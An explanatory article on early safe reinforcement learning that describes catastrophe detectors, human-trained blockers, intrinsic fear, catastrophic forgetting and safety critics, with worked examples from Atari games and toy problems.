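# Learned catastrophe detectors and human-trained blockers in early safe reinforcement learning

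## What are catastrophe detectors, and what problem were they meant to solve?

A catastrophe detector is a learned model that estimates how likely a state or action is to be, or lead to, an outcome so bad that it must never happen. Between 2016 and 2018, several machine learning researchers proposed running such a model beside a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns a task by trial and error. The agent would keep experimenting, and the detector would raise an alarm when a catastrophe was about to happen. The researchers tested the idea on toy problems and Atari video games, where mistakes are harmless, but intended it for robots, cars and other machines that can injure people.

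### How a reinforcement learning agent learns

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses a fictional office-cleaning robot to illustrate the accidents that learning systems might cause. At each moment the robot is in some state, which includes where it stands, where the dirt is and what it is holding. It picks an action, such as rolling forward or lowering the mop. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number that is perhaps 1 when the floor is clean and 0 otherwise. The robot's policy is the rule that turns states into actions. Learning means changing the policy so that it collects more reward.

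Early rewards usually count for more than late ones. The designer picks a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiplies each reward by γ once for every step of delay. The agent then maximises the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, called the return. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) works through the case γ = 0.99. Measured from the start, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the robot has a slight reason to prefer the shorter route to a clean floor.

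A new robot starts with no information about which actions earn reward, so it has to explore by sometimes taking actions that do not look best on present knowledge. In the simplest method, ε-greedy exploration, the robot acts at random with a small probability ε and takes the best-looking action the rest of the time.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) first divides reinforcement learning methods into two broad families, model-free and model-based. A model-free agent learns what to do directly from experience. A model-based agent first learns a model of how the environment responds to its actions, then uses it to work out a policy. For example, a model-free mopping robot learns that a certain stroke tends to be followed by reward, while a model-based one can also predict where the water will run.

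The experiments on catastrophe detectors relied on two model-free agents. One is the deep Q-network, or DQN, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained on seven Atari games. Its neural network takes in the last four screen images and puts out a Q-value for every available action: the return to expect from taking that action now and playing as well as possible afterwards. During training the program adjusts Q(s, a), its estimate for action a in state s, towards

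r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

the reward that the action brought plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state s′. The program does not train on its moves in the order in which it makes them. It stores them in a replay buffer and draws random samples, because successive frames of a game resemble each other too closely to make good training data. The buffer of 2013 held the million most recent frames, and new experience overwrote old experience whatever its importance.

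The other agent is A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which DeepMind researchers introduced in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A3C is a policy-gradient method, meaning that its network outputs a probability for each action and training adjusts those probabilities directly to raise the return. A second output, the critic, estimates how good the current state is, so that training makes an action more likely only when it does better than expected. Several copies of the agent play in parallel and explore in different ways. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), this variety stabilizes training enough that A3C needs no replay buffer. A3C therefore learns from its current policy's recent actions and doesn't store older mistakes.

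### Why trial and error conflicts with "never even once"

A cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but not with pushing a wet mop into an electrical outlet, Amodei and colleagues' example of exploration gone wrong. A model-free robot can't tell these apart in advance. Its designer can attach a heavy penalty to short circuits, but the robot learns nothing from the penalty until it has received it. As Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) noted in *Trial without Error*, a model-free agent without prior knowledge will avoid a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action, or a similar one, and learned from the result.

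Suppose the robot has five possible actions beside an outlet, one of which would cause a short circuit, and it acts at random one time in ten, the rate at which the 2013 DQN settled. Random exploration alone then gives a 2 per cent chance of a short circuit at each moment beside the outlet, and about an 87 per cent chance of at least one after a hundred such moments. Because a neural network generalises to similar actions, a robot that has ruined one outlet may leave the next one alone, but this does not protect the first outlet.

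In most of the field, the harm an agent could do while exploring hardly mattered. Amodei and colleagues observed that an Atari game limits how bad a mistake can be, while a robot helicopter can fly into the ground. They also warned that more sophisticated exploration is not necessarily safer, because an agent that pursues a coherent bad plan over many steps could do more harm than one that acts randomly.

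Saunders and colleagues considered two solutions and found neither sufficient on its own. The agent could make its mistakes in a simulator, but nobody can simulate people accurately enough for many tasks, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people. The agent could also begin by imitating a careful human, but any difference between its behaviour and the human's could still produce an unsafe action, and further reinforcement learning might bring back the behaviour that imitation had prevented. In 2017, they saw more promise in future work on model-based agents, which might learn enough from safe regions to predict the danger of an action nobody has tried, much as chemists know to avoid certain substances to which no human has been exposed.

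### Catastrophes, detectors and their errors

Christiano (2016), in *Learning with catastrophes*, defined a catastrophe as an event that people are unwilling to let happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. Saunders and colleagues similarly called an action catastrophic if a human overseer would find it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. A learner car that drives too slowly is performing badly, but the overseer can tolerate that. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, used a looser definition that covers states a good policy would rarely or never visit. A method that reduces crashes a hundredfold but doesn't eliminate them would be a large success under this looser definition, but would still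 fail under the strict one.

Automatic emergency braking is an everyday example of a detector. A neural network examines the camera image and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for how likely a collision is, and the car brakes when the score passes a threshold. A false negative is a missed catastrophe, such as when someone in dark clothing steps into the road and the score stays below the threshold. A false positive is an alarm over something safe, such as when the car brakes for a drifting plastic bag.

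A lower threshold misses fewer catastrophic actions but blocks more harmless ones. Saunders and colleagues suggested starting with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless actions, and raising it gradually until the agent has enough freedom to learn its task. They preferred to err towards false positives because so few misses are acceptable under the strict standard. A detector that catches 999 of every 1,000 catastrophic actions would be excellent by the usual standards of image recognition, but it would still miss about ten if the agent attempted 10,000 such actions during training.

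Even a correct alarm can come too late to prevent a catastrophe. A catastrophe is locally avoidable if changing the last action before it happens is enough to avert it. For example, a driver moving slowly through a car park can brake on seeing a child ahead, but braking won't help a driver who notices an icy bend only after entering it too fast, because the mistake came several seconds earlier. Saunders and colleagues drew the same contrast in Pong, where a player can steer the paddle out of a forbidden zone at the last moment but often cannot save a point already lost through an error hundreds of frames earlier. Preventing catastrophes that are not locally avoidable takes much more understanding of the environment, and the researchers limited their experiments to those that are.

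### Two uses for an alarm

When a detector raises an alarm, the system around it can lower the agent's reward or stop the action. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) lists both among the possible approaches to safe exploration, citing Lipton and colleagues for the first and Saunders and colleagues for the second.

Lowering the reward is a form of reward shaping, which means adding bonuses or penalties to steer what an agent learns. Lipton and colleagues' method, intrinsic fear, uses the detector's score to set the penalty. The action still goes ahead, and the penalty affects behaviour only through later learning. It therefore helps if the detector responds early, in what they called danger states, which are only a small number of steps from a catastrophe. The agent can then learn to turn back without causing a catastrophe each time. Detector errors have fairly mild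 effects, since a false positive makes a harmless state unattractive and a false negative removes one warning among many.

A detector used to stop actions is called a blocker. It intercepts the agent's proposed action and sends a safe one to the environment instead. Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning (HIRL), from Saunders and colleagues, trains a blocker on a human overseer's decisions and also penalises the agent for attempting blocked actions. Only blocking can in principle meet the strict standard from the first step of training, because it does not depend on what the agent has learned. But blocking also makes the detector's errors more serious. Every false negative leads to a catastrophe if the agent attempts the action, and too many false positives can make the task impossible to learn. Blocking at the last moment also works only if the catastrophe is locally avoidable.

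Either way, the detector needs a source of knowledge about catastrophes. Leike and colleagues avoided this problem in one of their test environments, where a robot that is not waterproof must cross an island without touching the sea. At every step, the environment gives the robot its distance from the nearest water, and the robot is supposed to keep that distance above zero throughout training. Few real settings provide such a measurement. A catastrophe detector is an attempt to learn one from examples, which must come either from past catastrophes or from people who can foresee them.

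### Forerunners

Engineers had been working on parts of this for some time. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) proposed two components to let an agent experiment on industrial plant without damaging it. The first, a safety function, is effectively a learned detector. Before the agent acts, the function estimates the lowest single reward that would follow if the agent took the action and then handed control to the second component, a backup policy. The backup policy is a cautious controller meant to return the plant to familiar, safe conditions. Many plants already have a controller that could serve. Otherwise, the agent's designers can train one to maximise the lowest single reward still to come, instead of the sum of rewards that an ordinary agent maximises.

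Their test case was a simplified gas turbine with two variables, fuel and humming. Burning more fuel earns more reward, but above a certain level it also makes the combustion chamber hum, and heavy humming can damage the turbine. They called a transition fatal if its reward fell below −1, and a state supercritical if no policy starting from it could guarantee avoiding a fatal transition. In their equations, a supercritical state can still have a high reward. With fuel at 0.9 and humming at 1.8, the reward is about 3.1, well over twice the average that the best possible policy earns. But the catastrophe that follows is not locally avoidable, because the humming grows faster than the controls can cut the fuel. Even if the agent reduces fuel at every step, the fourth step brings a reward of about −2.2.

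The agent explored most of the safe region without a fatal transition and collected enough data to learn a policy as good as the optimum. When Hans and colleagues replaced the ready-made backup policy with one learned from a short demonstration of 324 transitions, exploration stayed safe but covered less ground, because the safety function began rejecting actions earlier than necessary. They left open how to handle states with many dimensions and how to estimate the safety function's errors, and an agent that takes camera images as input faces both problems. Researchers still use backup policies. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system that trains an additional one to enlarge the region it can guarantee to be safe.

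*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) sorted this work into two groups. Some methods change what the agent maximises, for instance by giving weight to the worst case or to the variance of the return. Others keep the same goal but change how the agent explores, using a risk measure or outside knowledge such as demonstrations and a teacher's advice. García and Fernández argued that agents in high-risk environments need outside knowledge because they cannot avoid every undesirable state through their own experience alone. An agent exploring at random has to visit a state before it can label it as bad. In their earlier work, García and Fernández had used unfamiliarity as a warning sign, so the agent asked a teacher for help whenever the current state was too far from every state in its memory, though they conceded that by then it might be too late.

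The following year, Amodei and colleagues considered the problem for deep reinforcement learning. They noted that engineers could often manage with a hard-coded override, such as a routine that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand, but nobody could list everything that might go wrong for an agent that runs a power grid.

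Another alternative on their list was to have a person check potentially dangerous actions, but they doubted that this would scale. The agent might need to explore too often for human checking to be practical, or too fast for anyone to judge. It would also have to recognize which actions were risky enough to refer to a human, and it would need something safe to do while it waited for an answer. Learned detectors moved the risk assessment from the agent to a separate model.

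## Why was a large penalty for catastrophes not enough?

Penalizing a catastrophe is the simplest way to discourage it, but in experiments from 2016 and 2017, agents that had learned to avoid a catastrophe kept going back to it. In principle, if the cleaning robot loses more reward from a short circuit than it could ever earn by mopping, it ought to stop causing short circuits after the first few. Those first few would still fail the strict standard, but the method might be acceptable for machines whose accidents are expensive and not deadly.

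### How the lesson disappears

The researchers blamed catastrophic forgetting, a neural network's loss of what it learned earlier once that experience becomes rare in its training data. (The adjective refers to the severity of the loss, not to accidents.)

Suppose the cleaning robot is controlled by a DQN. It shorts an outlet several times, and each accident goes into its replay buffer. Training on those accidents lowers the Q-value of pushing the mop towards an outlet, so the robot stops doing it. New experience of cleaning floors without short circuits then gradually replaces the accidents in the buffer. Training keeps adjusting the network's weights to fit this newer experience. Because the same weights also produce the Q-values near outlets, those values change too, and the buffer no longer contains accidents that would correct them. Eventually the Q-value of pushing the mop towards an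 outlet rises enough that the robot does it again, which adds a new accident to the buffer.

The size of the penalty matters little because a penalty changes the network only when training draws a sample that contains it. If ten accidents remain in a buffer of a million and each update uses 32 samples, about one update in 3,000 includes an accident. Once the buffer has overwritten all ten, the penalty no longer changes the network, whatever its size. A larger penalty initially pushes the Q-value down further, so it has further to drift back up, but Saunders and colleagues cautioned that deep reinforcement learning algorithms can't always handle rewards that are extreme outliers.

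Lipton, Kumar and colleagues named the problem after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth must push a boulder uphill forever because it always rolls back down. *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016), an early version of their paper on intrinsic fear, describes a self-driving car that had to hit a few pedestrians every so often to remember that this is undesirable. A bigger buffer would only delay the relapse. Even if the agent kept every experience and sampled them all equally, catastrophes would become a vanishing share as safe experience accumulated. An agent that stores its values in a table avoids the problem, since changing one entry doesn't affect the others, but no table can hold an entry for every image a camera might produce.

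### A hill and a pole

Lipton and colleagues designed a game called Adventure Seeker to demonstrate the curse. The player starts at a position between 0.25 and 0.75 on a hill that runs from 0 to 1 and slopes upward to the right. On each turn the player moves 0.01 to the left or right, and the game adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The reward for the turn equals the player's position, so it increases toward the top of the hill. The game ends if the player falls off either end.

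The player can solve this game with a single threshold, moving right when below it and left when above it. If the threshold is 0.9, the noise will almost never carry the player the last 0.1 to the edge, because the player keeps stepping back. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying near the threshold gives a return of about 90. Continuing over the edge gives about ten more rewards of just under 1 and then nothing, for a return of roughly 9, a tenth as much.

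The DQN in their experiment, a small network with one hidden layer of 128 units, quickly learned a good policy and stopped falling. With further training, it collapsed into always moving right. Lipton and colleagues attributed this to the shape of the reward. Moving further right is better everywhere a competent player spends its time, except in the last few hundredths of the hill. Once falls are rare in the data, little stops the network from extending this trend over the edge.

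Adventure Seeker shows that the failure can happen, but not that it is common, because the game was designed to produce it. Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in the field, is better evidence of how common the failure is. The agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it, and earns 1 for every step that the pole stays up and the cart stays on the screen. It sees only the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. A perfect policy never drops the pole, but the DQN settled into failing at a constant rate per step.

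Lipton and colleagues tried to make up for the missing data by sampling catastrophic states more often during training, but the result was no better than an ordinary DQN. One possible reason is that the decision that mattered came before the catastrophe. They noticed that in Cart-Pole it is already too late to correct course five moves before a failure. Replaying the failure teaches the network that a doomed state is bad, but the Q-value of the earlier decision depends on a chain of estimates, each computed from the next and each liable to drift. They concluded that the agent needs to learn about a whole zone of danger around the catastrophe. Intrinsic fear provides such a zone, and the same DQNs did far better on both problems with it.

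Neither toy problem had an explicit penalty for catastrophes. A player who fell off the hill lost only the reward it would have collected by staying on.

### A penalty larger than any score

As a comparison for HIRL, Saunders and colleagues trained agents with a large penalty for each catastrophic action. A human overseer blocked every catastrophe at the start of training, but after that, the penalties continued without the blocking. The penalties were so large that no later gain could make a catastrophe worthwhile. In Pong, where they defined a catastrophe as the paddle entering a zone at the bottom of the screen, the penalty exceeded the best score any agent achieved by 46 points, in a game that ends when one side reaches 21. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was dying on the first level, it exceeded the best score by 15,000 points.

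Penalised agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, which caused more than ten thousand in each game. But the penalised agents' catastrophe rate did not appear to be heading for zero in any of the games. In Road Runner, the agent sometimes got stuck with a policy that killed it quickly, so it kept receiving enormous penalties.

The third game, Space Invaders, is weaker evidence of forgetting. The catastrophe in this game was the agent shooting its own defensive barriers. The agent was a variant of DQN that clips every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty for a catastrophe could be no larger than the reward for hitting one enemy. The agent may have kept shooting the barriers because the penalty was too small to deter it, rather than because it forgot to avoid them.

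Catastrophes in Pong could also have persisted because of random action selection. The agent used A3C, which samples each action from the probabilities its network outputs, so even a well-trained agent will occasionally pick a bad one. To separate this effect from forgetting, Saunders and colleagues counted how often an agent attempted catastrophic actions while a blocker stopped them. They had the agent either sample its actions as usual or always take the most probable one, and they either let its network keep learning or froze it by setting the learning rate to zero.

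| Attempted catastrophes per episode in Pong (standard error) | Network still learning | Network frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Actions drawn at random | 0.012 (0.004) | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Most probable action every time | 0.079 (0.017) | 0 (0) |

Most of the attempts came from the network's continued learning, and random action choice accounts for a small remainder. Freezing the network reduced the attempts to a quarter when actions were random, and to none when they were not. Removing the randomness while the network was still learning raised the rate more than sixfold, to 0.079. A plausible explanation is that an agent that always takes its most probable action doesn't try the catastrophic action while that action's probability is slowly rising, so it receives no further penalty. Once the catastrophic action becomes the most probable, the agent takes it every time until training corrects the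 network.

Saunders and colleagues also tracked the probability the network assigned to a catastrophic action. Even after the agent mastered Pong, this probability kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. The agent was trained with A3C, which has no replay buffer, and it updated its network every 20 steps. Since it attempted a catastrophe about once in 100,000 frames, only one update in several thousand contained any information about the penalty.

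Because of these swings, the zero in the table depends on when the network was frozen. A network frozen while the probability was 0.3 would have kept attempting catastrophes indefinitely.

### Forgetting, or instability in general?

The Pong experiment shows that continued training causes relapses, but not how. The agent may relapse because its data no longer include catastrophes, or because each update disturbs behaviour across the whole network, regardless of the data. Later researchers have found evidence for both explanations.

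Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DQN in one room of a simulated building and then moved it to a second room where the best route ran in the opposite direction. The agent's input always identified the room, but its performance in the first room still collapsed. A simpler agent, which represented the two rooms with separate features, continued to perform well in the first room while it learned the second, much as an agent that stored its values in a table would.

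Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, came close to directly testing the replay buffer's role in forgetting. They taught simulated cars four kinds of parking in turn, with 500,000 steps for each. PPO, a policy-gradient method that discards its data after each round of updates, lost the first skill as soon as the second task began. So did a model-based agent, a type that Saunders and colleagues had hoped would do better. SAC, which has a replay buffer of a million steps, kept the skill until about step 1.25 million. By then, new data had replaced half the data from the first task, and the rest made up a quarter of the buffer. These results fit the 2016 account well, though each averages only three to five runs. They are also discouraging for anyone hoping to rely on a large buffer, since catastrophes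 make up far less than a quarter of a competent agent's experience.

When Nolle and colleagues mixed the four tasks from the start, each agent did about as well on every task as it had when trained on that task alone, so the networks had enough capacity for all four skills. Restricting changes to the weights behind old skills did little to protect them. PPO's average change in performance on earlier tasks improved only from −0.904 to −0.764 at best.

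In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul, Barreto and colleagues found evidence of general instability. They compared DQN-type agents before and after a single update, and the preferred action had changed in roughly a tenth of all states. They had asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates a change of that size would take, and the median guess was 1,000. Late in training on Pong, when the agent's play was arguably perfect, each update still changed about 5 per cent of its preferred actions.

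Missing data can't be the main cause of this churn. Schaul and colleagues continued training a well-trained agent while holding the distribution of its training data constant, and the churn stayed at a similar level. It dropped sharply only when they replaced the deep network with a linear model. They concluded that churn arises from noisy updates to a network in which every update can affect the output for every state. The agent would therefore have trouble avoiding catastrophes even if its replay buffer never lost anything.

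Churn alone is still an unlikely explanation for the relapses in Pong. Much of it is harmless, because in many states several actions lead to the same result. It also shrank when Schaul and colleagues used a training method that widens the gap in value between the best action and the rest. That gap should be very wide for an action whose penalty exceeds all the reward available in a game. Ordinary churn could make the agent choose such an action only if the gap had first narrowed, which would happen if the relevant data were lost. Forgetting and churn therefore probably work together. Nobody has tested this on the original Pong agent. Schaul and colleagues mainly studied DQN-type agents and found only a preliminary sign of high churn in A3C's family.

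Other work suggests that forgetting is not limited to early agents or badly chosen games. *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (2020) reported that in most Atari games, learning in one part of the game damages what the agent has learned about other parts. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how unintended changes in an agent's value estimates cause unintended changes in its policy, which feed back into the estimates. Sanati, Lee and colleagues found in *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) that ordinary neural network training loses some earlier information even when the data never change. One of their examples was a DQN learning Cart-Pole, the same exercise as in 2016. They also found that networks learn fastest with a moderate amount of forgetting, so an engineer who suppresses it completely can expect slower learning.

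The frozen row of the Pong experiment suggests a simpler remedy, which is to stop training at a good moment and keep that version. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to choose the moment. Across seven simulated control tasks, PPO's performance repeatedly fell below its earlier best. They recommended testing saved versions regularly, and used five episodes per test in their own set-up. This finds a version with a high average score but is much less useful against rare catastrophes. An agent that attempts a catastrophe in 1.2 per cent of its episodes, like the ordinary Pong agent, would pass a five-episode test without an attempt about 94 per cent of the time.

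Large pretrained models seem to forget less, at least under some kinds of training. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), robot-control models built on pretrained vision and language networks learned a series of tasks by reinforcement learning with little forgetting. Forgetting returned when the researchers removed the pretrained model, the learning from the model's own current behaviour, or LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that a language model kept more of its earlier abilities under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples written by others. The size of that advantage is in dispute, since *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning forgets far less than earlier studies had reported.

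*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the claim that reinforcement learning is inherently resistant to forgetting. On a more varied set of tasks, models that work with both images and text still forgot earlier tasks under standard reinforcement learning. Common training methods penalise a model for departing from its previous behaviour, but they measure that change on data from the current task, while the forgetting occurs on data from earlier ones. The penalised Pong agent had much the same problem nine years earlier. Its penalty applied only when the paddle entered the forbidden zone, but the drift happened while the paddle was elsewhere.

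## How does intrinsic fear work, and what did it achieve?

Unlike an ordinary penalty, intrinsic fear penalises the agent in the states that lead up to a catastrophe, when it may still have time to avoid it, and stores examples of those states so that later experience can't displace them. On Lipton and colleagues' two toy problems, agents with intrinsic fear had far fewer catastrophes than ordinary ones. In Atari games, the clearest gain was in the agents' scores.

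### How the agent learns fear

The agent uses a DQN to choose actions and a second network, the fear model, to estimate how likely a catastrophe is within the next k steps. The fear model takes a state s and outputs this estimate as a score F(s) between 0 and 1. The designer chooses k, called the fear radius. The program must be able to recognise a catastrophe once it has happened, which is easy in a game where the player loses a life, but nobody has to describe in advance which states lead to one.

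After a catastrophe, the program copies the last k states of the episode into a danger buffer and all the earlier ones into a safe buffer.

In Adventure Seeker, the fear radius was 5. For example, if a player starts at 0.75 and moves right every turn, then, ignoring the random noise, it passes through 26 positions from 0.75 to 1.00 before its next move carries it off the hill. The last five positions, 0.96 to 1.00, go into the danger buffer, and the 21 before them go into the safe buffer. In a second episode, the player climbs to 0.97, retreats to 0.90, then climbs again and falls. Its first visit to 0.97, 18 moves before the fall, goes into the safe buffer, and its second, four moves before the fall, goes into the danger buffer. Position 0.97 now has both labels, and the fear model learns an intermediate score for it.

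After each move, the program trains the fear model on a small batch of states, half from the danger buffer, labeled 1, and half from the safe buffer, labeled 0. This even split protects the fear model from forgetting danger states as accidents become rare.

Balanced sampling means that the score is no longer a true probability. Suppose 1 per cent of all recorded states are danger states. A state that leads to a catastrophe 1 per cent of the time will then appear equally often in both halves of the batches, so the fear model will learn to score it 0.5. The scores can still rank states from safer to more dangerous, but they overstate the risk when danger states are rare.

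The published algorithm also adds to these two buffers only when a catastrophe occurs, so once an agent stops having catastrophes, the fear model gets no new examples of safe states.

### How fear changes the agent's behaviour

The fear score enters the DQN's training target. For a move from state s to state s′ with reward r, the target becomes

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′),

where λ, the fear factor, sets how heavily fear counts. (The formula printed in the paper omits γ.) If the move ends in a catastrophe, the target is simply r − λ. In Adventure Seeker, Lipton and colleagues set λ to 40, so moving to a position with a fear score of 0.5 costs the agent 20, when the most it can earn in a turn is about 1. Each Q-value also feeds into the Q-values of earlier moves, so some of this cost reaches positions outside the danger zone and the agent learns to stop short of it.

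Intrinsic fear gives the DQN a more direct signal than the replayed failures that had not helped it. The fear model uses what actually happened to label the state five moves before a failure, and the penalty applies to that state immediately rather than reaching it through a chain of estimates.

The fear model can do harm early in training, when it has seen too little data. An untrained Cart-Pole agent drops the pole in fewer than 20 steps. With a fear radius of 20, every state then goes into the danger buffer and none into the safe one, so the model learns that everything is dangerous. Lipton and colleagues therefore raised the fear factor linearly from zero to its full value, λ, over the first T steps. T was 1,000 in Adventure Seeker and a million in Cart-Pole, so for much of that period the Cart-Pole agent had little more protection than an ordinary DQN.

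The designer has to know roughly how long before an accident the danger begins. Lipton and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because a single number is an easy way to convey knowledge about an environment too complex to describe. But the method suits only environments where some states are closer to danger than others. In driving, for example, a car can't run over a pedestrian in the next second if nobody is nearby. Lipton and colleagues expected the method to fail where a single action could cause a catastrophe from any state.

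### What the theorems guarantee

A penalty on danger states could make the agent too timid to do its job. Lipton and colleagues' first theorem limits how much reward it can lose this way. Let J(π) be the average reward per step that a policy π earns in the original task, and let J_F(π) be its average after subtracting the fear penalty. Let π* be the best policy for the original reward and π̃ the best one for the penalised reward. If π* spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, then

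J(π̃) ≥ J(π*) − λε.

The proof has three steps:

1. The fear score is never more than 1, so the penalty costs π* at most λ in each danger state. Therefore J_F(π*) ≥ J(π*) − λε.
2. π̃ is the best policy under the penalised reward, so J_F(π̃) ≥ J_F(π*).
3. Fear only ever subtracts reward, so J(π̃) ≥ J_F(π̃).

Together, these give the result. The first step assumes that safe states have a fear score of zero.

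With ε = 0.01 and the fear factor of 0.5 used in the Atari games, the agent loses at most 0.005 of reward per step. With Adventure Seeker's factor of 40, the limit is 0.4 per step. That guarantee is weak, because a good player earns about 0.9 per step and the limit would allow an agent to earn only 0.5, which it could get by staying halfway up the hill. The guarantee is useful in this game only because a good player almost never enters the danger zone, which makes ε much smaller than 0.01.

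The same inequalities also limit how much danger the new policy accepts. Suppose the detector is perfect, with a score of exactly 1 in danger states and 0 everywhere else. Let ε now be the exact fraction of time that π* spends in danger, and ε̃ the fraction for π̃. The second step of the proof then becomes

J(π̃) − λε̃ ≥ J(π*) − λε,

which rearranges to λ(ε − ε̃) ≥ J(π*) − J(π̃). The right-hand side can't be negative, because π* is the best policy for the original reward. So ε̃ ≤ ε, and the new policy visits danger no more often than the old one. If an agent always passes through k danger states on its way to a catastrophe, its catastrophe rate is also at most ε/k per step. For ε = 0.01 and k = 5, that allows one catastrophe every 500 steps.

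The theorem does not limit catastrophes during training. It compares two policies that are already optimal, while most of the accidents happen under the imperfect policies that come before. It also assumes a perfect detector, which the agent lacks at that stage because it has to learn the detector from its own accidents. Finally, the theorem does not guarantee that a neural network will find the optimal policy and keep it.

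The second theorem bounds the reward lost when the fear model makes mistakes. The bound falls with more training examples and grows with the fear factor and the complexity of the functions that the fear model could represent. It also depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Planning with a smaller discount factor makes the agent less sensitive to the fear model's errors, but also leads it to neglect later rewards.

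An appendix adds another term because the fear model and the agent keep changing each other. The fear model shapes the agent's policy, which determines the states the agent visits, and those states train the next version of the fear model. The new version changes the policy again and may send the agent to states that the fear model's training data hardly covered. This is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it is later used in. The extra term is λ/(1 − γ) times the total difference between how often the old and new policies visit each state, where γ is the discount factor used for planning. For λ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 50. More data from the old policy doesn't shrink this term.

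### Toy problems and Atari games

In all five runs of Adventure Seeker, the agent with intrinsic fear learned within 14 episodes to stay on the hill indefinitely and had no catastrophes after that. Lipton and colleagues also checked whether the DQN's failures came from learning about one policy from another policy's data. They tried an agent without intrinsic fear that learned the values of its own current behaviour, and it kept having catastrophes too.

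Cart-Pole was harder, and results depended heavily on the fear radius. An ordinary DQN typically had 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes. With a short fear radius, some agents survived for millions of steps with only a few hundred catastrophes, while others did badly. In the failed runs, the fear model's score rose above 0.5 for exactly the five moves before each catastrophe. The model had learned its labels well, but five moves were too few to save the pole. In the better runs, the scores were often between 0.1 and 0.5, which seems to have given the agent an earlier and more gradual warning.

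Lipton and colleagues then widened the radius to 20 so that some states would appear in both buffers and receive intermediate scores. The fear model therefore helped more when its labels were less clear-cut. Classifiers are ordinarily judged by how well their output matches the labels, but this was a poor guide to whether the fear model would prevent accidents.

They used a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5 in the Atari games, and counted each lost life as a catastrophe. In Seaquest, the player earns points by shooting fish under water and must surface for oxygen. Over three runs, agents with intrinsic fear scored significantly higher than ordinary DQNs but had a similar catastrophe rate, which was disappointing for safety. The agents seemed to have fewer catastrophes early on, then to switch to a style of play that earned more points but led to more catastrophes. With a penalty of at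 most 0.5, an agent can still gain more reward by taking risks than by avoiding them.

The 2018 version of the paper added Asteroids and Freeway, where the gains in reward were larger. In Freeway, the player steers a chicken across a busy road and scores only by reaching the other side. An ordinary DQN that explored at random scored nothing in the first few thousand episodes, while the agent with intrinsic fear improved rapidly. Fear probably helped by supplying feedback that the game lacks. The player loses no points when a car hits the chicken, but the fear model learns from the collision. This result supports Lipton and colleagues' observation that intrinsic fear can speed up learning, but it is weaker evidence that intrinsic fear makes agents safe.

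### Fear without the agent's own accidents

Even in its best results, intrinsic fear reduces later catastrophes by learning from earlier ones. With a radius of 20, each catastrophe yields at most 20 danger states, so collecting 1,000 of them takes at least 50 catastrophes, which is acceptable for a simulated pole but not for a real car.

McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, tried to derive a fear signal from people instead. When a person is frightened, the body diverts blood away from the fingers, which weakens the pulse there. Four experienced drivers each steered a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes with a sensor on one finger. McDuff and Kapoor then trained a neural network to predict the strength of the driver's pulse from the view through the windscreen. It predicted a weaker pulse, and so more fear, when the car was close to walls or turning in a tight space,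 whether or not a collision followed.

A DQN then learned to drive on a weighted mix of the ordinary reward and the predicted pulse. With a suitable weight, it learned faster than it did on either one alone, and McDuff and Kapoor also reported fewer collisions during learning. Unlike intrinsic fear, this method gave the agent a warning signal before its first crash. The agent still crashed, since the signal changed only its reward. The signal also depended on what frightens people, and a driver's pulse doesn't respond to a hazard the driver hasn't noticed.

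### Replacing the radius with a safety critic

By 2020, researchers were turning to a detector that they called a safety critic. It learns the danger of an action in the same way that a DQN learns its value. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained one towards the target

I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γₛ Q(s′, a′),

where I(s) is 1 if the agent has already failed and 0 otherwise, and γₛ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. An action that leads straight to a failure passes the full alarm back, apart from the discount, and each earlier action inherits a little less. With γₛ = 0.9, a failure that is certain to come in five steps gives a score of 0.59, and one that is certain to come in 20 steps gives 0.12. A fear radius of 5 would instead label the first situation 1 and the second 0.

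This gives the same gradual warning that worked in Cart-Pole, but without relying on muddled labels. The critic can also learn from episodes where nothing went wrong, because each state's score depends partly on the score of the next state. The critic scores an action before the agent takes it, so the system can reject that action, whereas the fear model scores only states and so judges an action by the state it led to.

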